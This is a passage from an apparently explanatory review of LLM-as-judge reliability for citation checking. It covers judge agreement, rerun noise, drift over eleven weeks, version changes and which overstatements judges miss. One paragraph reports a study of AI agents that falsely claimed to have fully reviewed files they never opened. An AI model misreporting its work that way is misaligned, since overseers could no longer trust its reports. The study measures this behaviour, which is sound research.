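| AttrScore, GPT-4o | 13, 20 | 5 | 92% | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| DeBERTa, GPT-4o | 53, 20 | 11 | 83% | 0.23 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

Agreement on "flagged" is about the same for all three pairs, but for different reasons. DeBERTa flagged nine of the 13 sentences that AttrScore flagged, and their agreement is low mainly because DeBERTa also flagged 44 others, as a stricter threshold would. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of sentences, but only five were the same, so these two judges disagree about which citations are bad. Random flagging would produce an overlap of about one. Five is still a small number to rely on, and the confidence interval for this pair's agreement on "flagged" runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

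Goo and colleagues conclude that no single checker's flags can be trusted. A developer who sent a reviewer only the 20 sentences GPT-4o flagged would miss 42 that DeBERTa flagged. Without human labels, the developer could not tell how many of those 42 needed review.

### When flags are common

In other studies, the judges flag a much larger share of claims, and the agreement statistics are then closer together. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) had two checkers score 9,226 cited claims. The main judge accepted 51%, and the second, a trained checker called HHEM-2.1-Open, accepted 52%. They gave different verdicts on a quarter of the claims, about 2,300 in all, with a kappa of 0.50, but the totals were similar because the disagreements were split almost evenly between the two directions.

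Agreement was better in a clinical setting. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had 14 models answer questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quote to every claim. The main judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rated how far the quotes supported each claim. Its kappa was 0.79 with GPT-5-mini and 0.65 with Grok 4.3. The main judge rated about 55% of roughly 7,000 claims as fully supported, a split even enough to keep chance agreement modest. The judges also had short quotes to assess instead of long passages, which may have made their task easier. On 70 claims that two of the researchers labelled, the main judge agreed with each of them (0.86 and 0.81) about as well as they agreed with each other (0.85).

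Judges can also differ on graded scores. *MÖVE*, a benchmark by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), compares 39 language models on tasks from German public administration. To test how much the scores depended on the judge, the researchers had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same 200 outputs on several measures. They measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which resembles kappa but can handle graded scores and more than two judges. For faithfulness to the source, alpha was 0.51, below the conventional minimum of 0.67 for acceptable agreement.

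GPT-4o Mini gave an average faithfulness score of 0.823 and Mistral-Large-3 gave 0.898. If the score is the share of supported claims, as in RAGAS, they judged an average of 17.7% and 10.2% of claims unsupported, respectively. GPT-4o Mini was the strictest judge on 90% of the outputs. Dalerci and colleagues read cases where the judges' scores differed widely and found that GPT-4o Mini rejected a causal link unless the source stated it explicitly, while Llama accepted links a reader could infer.

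The judges also disagreed about which outputs were more faithful. The average rank correlation between them was only 0.55, whereas a constant difference in strictness would have left the outputs in the same order. Depending on the measure, scores varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, so random variation between runs can't account for all of the disagreement.

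The judges' agreement also depended on the task. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.68 on question answering and 0.55 on summaries, where the judges could differ more over what counts as accurate. Dalerci and colleagues note that human annotators typically reach only 0.4 to 0.7 on similar judgments, so the models may not be the main source of the disagreement.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested many more judges, 21 from nine providers. They asked the judges which of two answers was better or correct, not whether evidence supported a claim. They then compared each judge's choices with reference labels rather than with other judges' choices. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, raw agreement with the labels ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51.

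Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), chance agreement is a third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure also leaves out every comparison that the human annotators called a tie, which probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. On RewardBench, which has only two possible labels, the average gap is 10 points, close to what the correction for chance would produce. The warning against relying on raw agreement still holds, but the MT-Bench gap of 34 to 41 points overstates how much chance contributes.

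Their results show that the choice of judge can matter a lot on a hard task. On the 350 items of JudgeBench, which tests objective correctness, agreement with the reference labels (kappa) ranged from 0.27 for Mixtral 8x22B to 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6. A good result on one task also did not reliably predict a good result on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. None of the three benchmarks tests whether a source supports a claim, so a high rank on any of them is weak evidence that a judge will check citations well.

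### Newer judges

Goo and colleagues compared three checkers in pairs. The only prompted judge among them, GPT-4o, dates from 2024, but later models have so far not converged on a common standard.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) tested three judges from 2025 by having them grade 73 claims from 1 to 5. For the claims written by Gemini Deep Research, the average grade was 3.0 from GPT-5, 3.8 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.4 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while a human annotator's average was 2.7. GPT-5 matched the annotator's grade exactly on 56% of the 73 claims, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched it on 19%.

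Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini, on the same 624 citations from one long report in which the researchers had planted errors. The judges decided whether each source was on topic and whether it supported the claim. Counting both questions together, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a pass in 28.4% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 49.2%. These two had the lowest agreement of any pair, with a kappa of 0.54. GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest, at 0.86.

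On support alone, the false-flag rate ranged from 18% for GPT-5.4-mini to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B. The reference labels, which six judges proposed and a person then reviewed, mark about 82% of the citations as unsupported. The published error rates imply that GPT-5.4-mini marked about 74% as unsupported and GPT-OSS-120B about 88%. These shares differ by less than the false-flag rates because only about 18% of the citations were supported and could be wrongly flagged.

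Real systems usually have far fewer unsupported claims, so the judge's strictness matters more. Pačes-Wiles, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *EJAI*, built an assistant that answers residents' questions about data centers from public documents. Their judge found 126 of 128 factual claims supported, and a stricter judge found 116. The stricter judge lowered the support rate from 98.4% to 90.6%, which raised the rate of unsupported claims sixfold, from 1.6% to 9.4%.

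In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used the most recent judges of any of these studies. They trained two small models, based on Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, and collected 200 answers from each. Five judges then marked whether each answer contained an invented or unsupported claim, so the rates are shares of answers, not of claims.

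| Judge | Granite-based coach: answers flagged | Qwen-based coach: answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.2-30B | 3.5% | 4.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 11.5% | 14.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 15.5% | 19.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.5% | 39.0% |

The highest rate is about six times the lowest for one coach and nearly nine times for the other. Some of that range comes from Granite-4.2-30B, which seems to have missed obvious faults. It barely lowered its relevance scores for answers that ran on into repeated or unrelated text, while the other four judges marked those answers down sharply.

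The two commercial judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, still differ by a factor of two on the Qwen-based coach. Over all 400 answers, Claude flagged 69 and GPT flagged 121. The correlation DeShong and colleagues report between the two judges' verdicts implies that they flagged about 56 of the same answers. Their agreement on "flagged" is therefore about 0.59, roughly twice what Goo and colleagues found. GPT flagged about four-fifths of the answers that Claude did and about 65 others, which suggests that these two judges differ more in strictness than in what they count as a fault.

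No dental expert has graded the answers, so the extra flags could be real errors that Claude missed or supported statements that GPT rejected. The prompt is also ambiguous. It counts a claim as a fault if the patient scenario doesn't support it, but a coach has to use clinical knowledge that no scenario contains, so a strict judge could flag a correct textbook fact.

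## Does the same judge give the same score twice?

Part of any gap between two judges' scores could be noise within each judge. Language models normally choose each word partly at random, so the same claim and evidence can get a different verdict on the next call. Rerunning a judge on the same day usually changes its overall score very little, but the score can change a lot after a few weeks or when the developer moves to a newer version of the model.

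### Repeated calls on the same day

A setting called *temperature* controls how randomly the model chooses each word. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most probable next word, so in principle it should repeat itself exactly. Norman and colleagues summarise earlier retest studies in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature zero, but as little as 70% at temperature 1.

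A judge's scores can vary even at temperature zero. For the MÖVE benchmark, Dalerci and colleagues ran GPT-4o Mini at that setting with a fixed random seed and had it score 200 outputs per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average score were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, depending on the measure, and 0.014 wide for faithfulness. These widths are about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking, so neighbours could swap places on a rerun.

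Scores for single outputs varied more, with an average standard deviation of 0.043 for faithfulness. If errors are independent across outputs, averaging over 200 outputs divides this by √200, to about 0.003, which gives a 95% interval about 0.012 wide. That is close to what Dalerci and colleagues measured.

Yes-or-no verdicts behave similarly, because changes in opposite directions cancel. If *D* verdicts change on a rerun and each is equally likely to go either way, the number of flagged claims typically changes by about √*D*. With 300 claims and 36 changed verdicts (12%), that number would typically change by about six, or 2 percentage points.

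*Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports this pattern on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a judge picks the better of two chatbot answers. An identical rerun on the same day changed 21.2% of the outcomes for individual prompts, while the overall score moved by 0.5 to 1.2 points. The two chatbots were nearly equal in quality, so many of the judge's decisions were close.

How often verdicts change also depends on the judge. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, again on comparisons between chatbot answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed up to about 10%. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about 5% overall, but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the same models above the baseline in all ten runs. The two Sonnet judges' top three or top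 five models differed in roughly half of the pairs of runs.

The retest closest to judging whether evidence supports a claim is in *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025). Three open models each ran three times, judging whether summaries were consistent with their source articles. Agreement between runs is measured by Krippendorff's alpha. Accuracy is the average of the share of inconsistent summaries that the judge catches and the share of consistent summaries that it accepts, so guessing would score 50%.

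| Judge | Agreement between runs | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that switching off the random choice of words makes a judge less accurate. But the loss is at most 0.7 points and, for each model, no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, so it may not be real. Majority voting improved all three judges by one to three points.

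More recent judges can be steadier. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to review sets of files. They then examined 774 runs in which the agent had left some files unopened. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each agent's final report with a list of the files it had and hadn't opened, and judged whether the agent had admitted the gap, not mentioned it or falsely claimed a full review. The judging was done eight times, and all eight verdicts matched in 705 runs (91.1%). The overall rates changed by less than a point. This is good evidence of repeatability on a related task, but the judge was checking agents' reports about their own work against a short factual record. Deciding whether a long passage supports a claim may produce more borderline cases.

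How many times to repeat the judging depends on what the developer needs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a majority vote needed 11 trials on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 trials. A developer who wants to correct individual claims might need that many. One or two runs over a few hundred claims give a fairly stable overall rate, because errors cancel out.

### The same judge eleven weeks later

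*A Triple-Robustness Analysis of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Multi-Hop Requirements Traceability* (Akarsu, Büyükçolak and colleagues, 2026) found much larger changes when time passed between markings. The study compared five RAG systems that answer questions about aerospace software requirements. GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 read each answer with its retrieved passages and gave it one verdict, faithful or not, so the rates here are shares of answers. The researchers later had the judges mark the same 300 answers again, with the same passages.

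| Judge | Interval | Same verdict | Kappa | Change in share judged faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Same day | 88% | 0.76 | not reported |
| GPT-5.4 | 11 weeks | 56% | 0.14 | +15 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 11 weeks | 48% and 51% | −0.05 and 0.00 | +41 points |

GPT-4.1 has two figures because Akarsu and colleagues repeated the test on a second set of answers, produced with a different search model.

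About 168 of GPT-5.4's 300 verdicts matched, compared with about 264 if it had varied only as much as it did within a day. The published figures imply that about 88 answers went from unfaithful to faithful and about 44 went the other way, so the judge had not simply become more lenient. A pure shift of 15 points would have left 85% of the verdicts unchanged. Someone who compared only the two overall rates would miss most of these changes.

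About half of GPT-4.1's verdicts changed, and roughly nine in ten of those changes were towards "faithful". Eleven weeks after the first round, it also accepted 93% to 95% of a fresh batch of similar answers. If it accepted about as many of the old ones, its unsupported rate for them had fallen by about 41 points, from around 47% to around 6%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.13 even if every change had been towards acceptance, so the fall in the rate is more informative here than kappa. Akarsu and colleagues report no same-day retest for GPT-4.1, so its ordinary noise is unknown, but random changes to 150 verdicts would typically move the rate by only about 4 points.

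The drift also changed a research finding. One of the systems, GraphRAG, collects its passages by following links between requirements. In the first round, GPT-4.1's scores showed GraphRAG's answers becoming less faithful as questions required longer chains of links. This decline appeared with both search models, but GPT-5.4's scores showed it with only one. On the fresh batch, GPT-5.4's scores showed the decline with both search models, and GPT-4.1's scores no longer showed it with either. A team that used only GPT-4.1 could have reported the effect in one quarter and failed to replicate it in the next.

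### Why the embedder swap is not a retest

Akarsu and colleagues also changed the *embedder*, the model that turns questions and passages into lists of numbers so that the search step can match them. They compared GPT-5.4's verdicts under the two embedders for the same 300 combinations of question, system and repeat. The verdicts differed for 41% of the combinations, with a kappa of 0.14.

The 41% mixes verdicts that changed because the answers got better or worse with verdicts that changed for no good reason. With the new embedder, both the passages and the systems' answers changed in 94% of the 300 cases. If the first search finds a requirement and the answer states it correctly, but the second search misses it and the model fills the gap from memory, a good judge should accept the first answer and reject the second. Separating these two kinds of change would take human labels for both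 sets of answers.

GPT-4.1 changed only 26% of its verdicts after the same swap, with a kappa of 0.48. Akarsu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the judge causes part of the effect, and the two judges responded differently to the same new answers. GPT-4.1 was not necessarily the better judge, because a judge that overlooked real differences between answers would also change fewer verdicts. The eleven-week test avoids this problem because its inputs were identical. In that test, GPT-5.4 changed 44% of its verdicts, slightly more than when nearly all the inputs were new.

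### What can change behind a fixed model name

Both judges, GPT-5.4 (5 March 2026) and GPT-4.1 (14 April 2025), were dated snapshots on Microsoft's Azure platform. Developers choose dated snapshots so that the model stays the same. Akarsu and colleagues do not identify what changed.

The way providers run their models may be one cause. A server processes many users' requests together, and the grouping can change the order in which it adds numbers and so how it rounds them. In models that use only some of their parts for each request, other users' requests can also affect which parts the model uses. Ayyagari lists both effects, along with hardware changes, as likely but untested reasons why judges vary at temperature zero. The grouping changes from minute to minute, so any variation it causes on its own should show up in a same-day retest. It cannot easily explain a 41-point shift in one direction.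 A lasting change of hardware or serving software might explain such a shift, though nobody has shown this.

The provider might also change the model or the instructions around it. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, warn that a snapshot accessed over the internet is not guaranteed to keep the same weights, unlike a downloaded model. *Who Drifted* (2026) adds that a provider might change its prompt or policies without notice. The date might also matter, since some systems insert it into the model's initial instructions. In *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026), the researchers changed only that date and had GPT-5.4 compare each model's answers from before and after the change. When the two answers differed, GPT-5.4 preferred one of them in 61% to 73% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. The researchers varied the date for the models that wrote the answers,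 so this doesn't show that a judge's verdicts depend on it.

The cause could also be in the researchers' own software, such as a default setting or the code that reads the judge's reply. Because GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 both became more lenient over the same eleven weeks, a shared cause in the platform or the evaluation code seems at least as likely as separate changes to each model's weights. The evidence covers one interval and one vendor's models, so it can't show how common such drift is.

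Developers can detect drift in the scores without knowing its cause. *Who Drifted* proposes keeping a fixed set of already scored items, called anchors, and having the judge score one again at regular intervals among the new items. A change in the judge shifts the scores of both the anchors and the new items, while a decline in the system being tested lowers only the new items' scores.

### A newer version of the model

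Developers often replace a judge because they expect a newer or larger model to be better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested this with Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7. The judges chose between two answers on three datasets, and the researchers compared the judges' choices with human preferences or reference labels.

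That gave 18 comparisons between neighbouring models. After correction for multiple tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was a reliable improvement, and only on two of the three datasets. On LLMBar, whose wrong answers are written to look attractive, accuracy rose from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before it by more than 2.2 points. On a fourth dataset, where judges graded single answers to technical questions, Qwen3 32B matched the labels less often than the 1.7B model (53% against 60%), although the confidence intervals overlap.

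Two versions of a judge can be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. Suppose each is right on 300 of 400 yes-or-no items, but both are right on only 240. Each is then right on 60 items where the other is wrong, so they disagree on 120 items, or 30%. McNemar's test, which Yang and colleagues used, compares those two counts of 60 and finds no difference. Their result therefore means that most upgrades did not make the judges reliably more accurate, but not that scores from before and after an upgrade are comparable.

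Zhang and Yang had two versions of each of three open models rate several hundred machine-learning research proposals. They downloaded the models so that the weights could not change, and reran each version to see how much of the difference between versions was noise. Shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

| Change of version | Shift in average score | Share of the top 30% replaced | Excess over rerunning one version |
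|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B to 3.6 27B | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 27B to 4 31B | 0.11 stricter (may be chance) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 14 points |

A newer version of a model could be stricter or more lenient than the older one. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations, while the newer Qwen was more lenient than its predecessor. Gemma 4's average score was close to Gemma 3's, but it scored weak proposals much lower and strong ones higher, and the order of the proposals changed. Adding a constant to Gemma 4's scores would therefore not reproduce Gemma 3's.

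The new Mistral version failed as a judge of proposals because it gave 93% of them the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so a developer spot-checking the explanations would not have noticed the problem. The same version still separated good code reviews from bad ones.

The largest shift comes from peer review. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, released seven months apart. No paper went from unacceptable to acceptable. On a smaller sample of about two dozen papers, the five Opus versions from that period accepted 82%, 46%, 54%, 17% and 12%, in order of release, while human reviewers accepted 31%. Rerunning either the oldest or the newest version changed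 the verdict on only one paper, so random variation between runs cannot explain the gap. Stating in the prompt that about 30% of papers are accepted did not narrow it, as Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% and Opus 5.5 still accepted 12%.

Judging a whole paper involves more opinion than judging whether a passage supports a claim, so support scores may shift less between versions. The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on a separate set of 57. Most of the change was in the threshold for a verdict. Judging support also requires a threshold, so those scores could shift in the same way.

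### A repeatable judge can still be wrong

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. For example, a judge that marks every claim "supported" will always agree with itself. The imaginary lenient judge described earlier reports a rate of 14% when the true rate is 20%. More runs would narrow the uncertainty around 14% without bringing the estimate closer to 20%. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which says that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", found that judges scoring essays were consistent with themselves but wrong in a direction that depended on the judge.

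*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that some reliability statistics are even less informative about a judge than repeated runs. Classical test theory is the mathematics used to analyse exams, and developers have started to borrow its statistics because these need no human labels. Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements, and knew from the construction which statements each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5 then decided which ones were present. This task is close to checking whether evidence supports a claim, with the answer as the evidence and each statement as a claim.

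On the 180 answers with usable output, the judge accepted 10.4% of the statements that were absent, giving a catch rate of about 90%. It rejected 0.1% of those that were present, which is its false-flag rate.

Zhu then calculated KR-20, a statistic that is high when the items on a test agree about which candidates are strong:

KR-20 = *K*/(*K* − 1) × (1 − Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ) / *s*²),

where *K* is the number of checklist items, *p*ⱼ the share of answers marked as containing item *j*, and *s*² the variance of the total scores. The judge's verdicts gave 0.5223, and the correct verdicts gave 0.5231. Someone who read 0.52 as the judge's reliability would have to give a perfect judge the same poor mark.

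The KR-20 formula has no term for the judge. Its value depends heavily on how much the answers differ. If all the answers are about equally complete, their totals vary little and KR-20 is close to zero, however accurate the judge is. In simulations with the judge's overall error rate held at 4.7%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only the mix of answers. Two other statistics, which resemble the probability of a correct pass-or-fail decision, had similar problems. At pass marks from four to seven statements, a scorer that never errs got 0.54 to 0.68 on one and 0.75 to 0.85 on the other.

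Repeating the same prompt also doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. In an earlier pilot with 20 answers, Zhu's judge gave identical scores in two runs, so its reliability was 1.000 regardless of how good its verdicts were. Such a judge might still change its verdicts if someone reworded the instructions, and each developer uses only one wording. Zhu therefore recommends testing several wordings and using correct labels to measure how often the judge is wrong. The labels also show where the errors occur. Five of the 130 checklist statements accounted for 25 of this judge's 85 errors.

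## Why do judges differ in how much they flag?

A judge's reported rate, as explained earlier, combines correct flags on unsupported claims with false flags on supported ones. If *p* is the true share of unsupported claims, *c* the judge's catch rate and *f* its false-flag rate, the measured rate is

*q* = *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

Rogan and Gladen used this relationship in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

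Suppose 5% of 2,000 claims are unsupported, so 100 are unsupported and 1,900 are supported. Two imaginary judges check them all.

| Judge | *c* | *f* | Correct flags | False flags | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 0.60 | 0.02 | 60 | 38 | 4.9% |
| Strict | 0.95 | 0.20 | 95 | 380 | 23.8% |

The strict judge catches 35 more unsupported claims and raises 342 more false flags. False flags therefore make up about 91% of the gap between the two judges' flag rates.

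The lenient judge's 4.9% is almost exactly right because its 38 false flags nearly cancel its 40 misses. Real judges' errors can also cancel. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge that checked recommended titles against a catalogue made 24 errors, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points.

The formula can also be written as

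*q* = *f* + *p*(*c* − *f*).

If a judge flags unsupported claims more often than supported ones, the share of claims it flags can't fall below its false-flag rate. The strict judge would still flag 20% of the claims from a system that never wrote an unsupported one, and the lenient judge would flag 2%. Most of a judge's flags are false when the share of unsupported claims, *p*, is below *f*/(*c* + *f*). This threshold is 17% for the strict judge and 3% for the lenient one.

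If half the claims were unsupported, the two judges would flag 57.5% and 31% of all claims, less than a twofold difference. When 5% are unsupported, the difference is nearly fivefold. The choice of judge therefore makes the largest relative difference for systems that rarely write unsupported claims.

### The same judge on different data

The formula holds for any judge and any set of claims, but only if the values of *c* and *f* are for that judge on those claims. Developers usually measure them on a public dataset and then use the judge on different data. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) uses the term "judge-invariance assumption" for the idea that a judge's error rates on one model's outputs also apply to another's.

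Such an assumption can fail badly, as it did for the checkers that Goo and colleagues ran on scientific answers. The table below compares what the formula predicts from the checkers' SciFact operating points, with *p* = 5%, with what the checkers flagged in 300 cited sentences.

| Checker | *c* on SciFact | *f* on SciFact | Predicted rate | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B | 54% | 10% | 12% | 4.3% |
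| GPT-4o | 92% | 54% | 56% | 6.7% |
| DeBERTa-NLI | 97% | 75% | 76% | 17.7% |

AttrScore's flag rate comes closest to the predicted rate. Its false-flag rate on a larger SciFact sample was 6%, which could match the observed 4.3% if nearly all the citations were supported. For the other two judges, no value of *p* makes the predicted rate match the observed one, so their false-flag rates must have been much lower on the research answers. If 5% of those citations were unsupported, DeBERTa's false-flag rate on them was at most about 19%, even if every flag was false.

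Catch rates also change with the data. Goo and colleagues took a dataset of questions about research papers and made mismatches by pairing answers with the wrong passages from the same paper. They set a threshold at which AttrScore caught 90% of these mismatches. At the same threshold, it caught only 37% of SciFact's unsupported claims. In those SciFact pairs, the evidence is about the right topic but contradicts the claim, so they are harder to tell from supported pairs.

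Rewording the instructions also changes the operating point. On 802 SciFact pairs, AttrScore had a catch rate of 48% and a false-flag rate of 6% with one prompt, and 72% and 13% with another. If 5% of claims were unsupported, it would flag about 8% of claims with the first prompt and about 16% with the second. With the second prompt, its false-flag rate was 34% on a separate sample of 208 SciFact pairs, so the operating point may change even between two samples of the same dataset.

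Judges can be about equally good at separating supported from unsupported claims and still flag claims at very different rates. On SciFact, AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa each gave the supported claim the higher score in 87% to 90% of random pairs of one supported and one unsupported claim. When Goo and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that all three had the same catch rate, they needed similar amounts of human review. Much of the difference between their SciFact rates therefore comes from where each one sets its threshold. The small overlap between their flags on the 300 sentences shows that they still rank individual claims differently.

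Some developers write strictness into the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, who checked clinical claims against quotes from guidelines, tell their judge to choose the verdict that gives the claim less credit when it can't decide between two. They limit this rule to true toss-ups, but the judge has to decide which cases qualify.

### The claims that divide judges

A judge's threshold matters most for claims that go slightly beyond their source. Suppose one passage reports that, in a trial, a drug may reduce night-time symptoms in adults with mild asthma, and another adds that participants took it daily for 12 weeks. A strict judge could reject all four of these claims, and a lenient one could accept them.

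| Claim | How it departs from the source |
|---|---|
| The drug reduces night-time symptoms in adults with mild asthma. | Stronger wording: "may" is gone |
| The drug may reduce night-time symptoms in people with asthma. | Dropped qualifiers: "adults" and "mild" are gone |
| Taking the drug daily for 12 weeks may reduce night-time symptoms in adults with mild asthma. | Synthesis: neither passage supports it alone |
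| Adults with mild asthma may sleep better on the drug. | Plausible inference: neither passage mentions sleep |

The third claim can fail for purely technical reasons. AttrScore and DeBERTa check a passage one 600-character window at a time, so when a claim joins facts from distant parts of the passage, its support may not all fall within one window.

Studies that compare judges with people find most disagreement over intermediate cases. In the TREC evaluation, Thakur and colleagues found that assessors and GPT-4o differed mainly over partial support. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) sorted claims that models made about their users into four categories, from well supported to fabricated. The judge and the human annotator disagreed on 41 of about 400 claims. In 29 of these, they chose neighbouring categories, and they never chose opposite ends of the scale. One borderline question was whether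 a claim only paraphrased what the user had revealed or added one inference to it. In Mohammadi's hand checks, the borderline cases involved advice, emphasis and strengthened wording.

Leung and colleagues had a person decide 378 cases on which six judges had disagreed. Individual judges matched the person's decision on whether the source supported the claim only 43% to 67% of the time. These rates are low partly because of how the cases were selected, since at least one judge must be wrong in every case. But they also mean that none of the six could reliably settle the others' disagreements.

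Claims like the four about the asthma drug are hard to judge partly because nothing in the source contradicts them. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) had models compare 3,396 legal claims with the court opinions they cited. The strongest models reached 97% accuracy, but across models, missing support was harder to detect than contradiction. Models sometimes accepted unsupported claims even when given the full opinion. A judge can confirm a contradiction by finding one conflicting sentence, but it has to check the whole text to establish that support is missing.

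Giving the judge a label for overstatement doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026), the judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sorted claims from research papers into five categories, including "overstated" and "contradicted". Two PhD students then labelled 40 of the claims without seeing its verdicts. Both agreed with the judge on 9 of the 12 claims it had called supported, but on none of the 12 it had called overstated or contradicted. The students agreed with each other on 30 of the 40 claims, so the task wasn't entirely subjective. The sample is small and deliberately includes many rare labels, but the researchers decided not to rely on their comparison between overstated and supported claims.

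### Scope and strength

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested which kinds of overstatement judges detect. They distinguish a claim's *scope*, the range of cases it covers, from its *strength*, how firmly it is asserted. Suppose a study finds that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Writing that it may do so in all basins widens the scope, while writing that it substantially improves performance in that basin raises the strength.

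They had one model make small edits to claims and a model from another family check that each edit changed only what it was meant to. Three people, who didn't know which sentence was the original, then decided whether the edited sentence claimed more than the evidence allowed. This left 246 edits that overstated the evidence and 96 harmless ones that changed only formatting, tone or word order.

Seven judges from different developers graded sentences from four domains. Judges with different thresholds are hard to compare, so Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts themselves. For each judge, they chose a cut-off at which at least 90% of the harmless edits left the verdict unchanged.

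At these cut-offs, the judges correctly kept their verdict for an average of 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed it for only 31.9% of overstatements. They changed it for 38.3% of the scope edits and 26.2% of the strength edits, a gap of 12.1 points (95% interval 5.2 to 18.9).

| Edit | Kind | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Scope | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to a neighbouring domain | Scope | 44.5% |
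| Remove the conditions of the finding | Strength | 37.9% |
| Restate one observation as a general fact | Scope | 35.8% |
| Widen the population | Scope | 29.9% |
| Add an intensifier | Strength | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge | Strength | 21.0% |

Dropping "may" from the claim about the asthma drug removes a hedge, the kind of edit these judges detected least often. Detection also varied far more between judges than between the two kinds of edit. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 56% of the overstatements and Llama 4 Scout on 9%, although both rarely changed their verdicts on harmless edits. If a system often overstates its sources, two such judges could report very different rates even with their thresholds matched in this way.

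All seven judges noticed scope edits more often than strength edits, but the gap ranged from less than a point for Llama 4 Scout to 22 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The two categories also overlap, since judges noticed removed conditions more often than two of the four scope edits. Chen and colleagues report that grouping the edits by which words changed explains the results at least as well. The type of edit is therefore a better guide to whether judges will notice it than the broad category. The judges were mostly small, inexpensive models, so the strongest current ones may notice more. Chen and colleagues also state in their abstract that an instruction to be accurate affects scope and strength in opposite ways, but they did not measure this effect.

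They treat overstatement as separate from support and regard both versions of each sentence as supported. Under the "according to" test, however, a source about one basin doesn't support a claim about all basins. If a judge prompt doesn't mention overstatement, the model may apply either standard.

### More lenient or stricter than people

Human readers also differ in how much support they require, so a judge can be lenient by one group's standard and strict by another's. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, the judge in a benchmark for AI-written research reports. They gave 15 researchers 80 claims with excerpts from the cited sources and told them to mark a claim as fully supported only if the sources supported every part of it.

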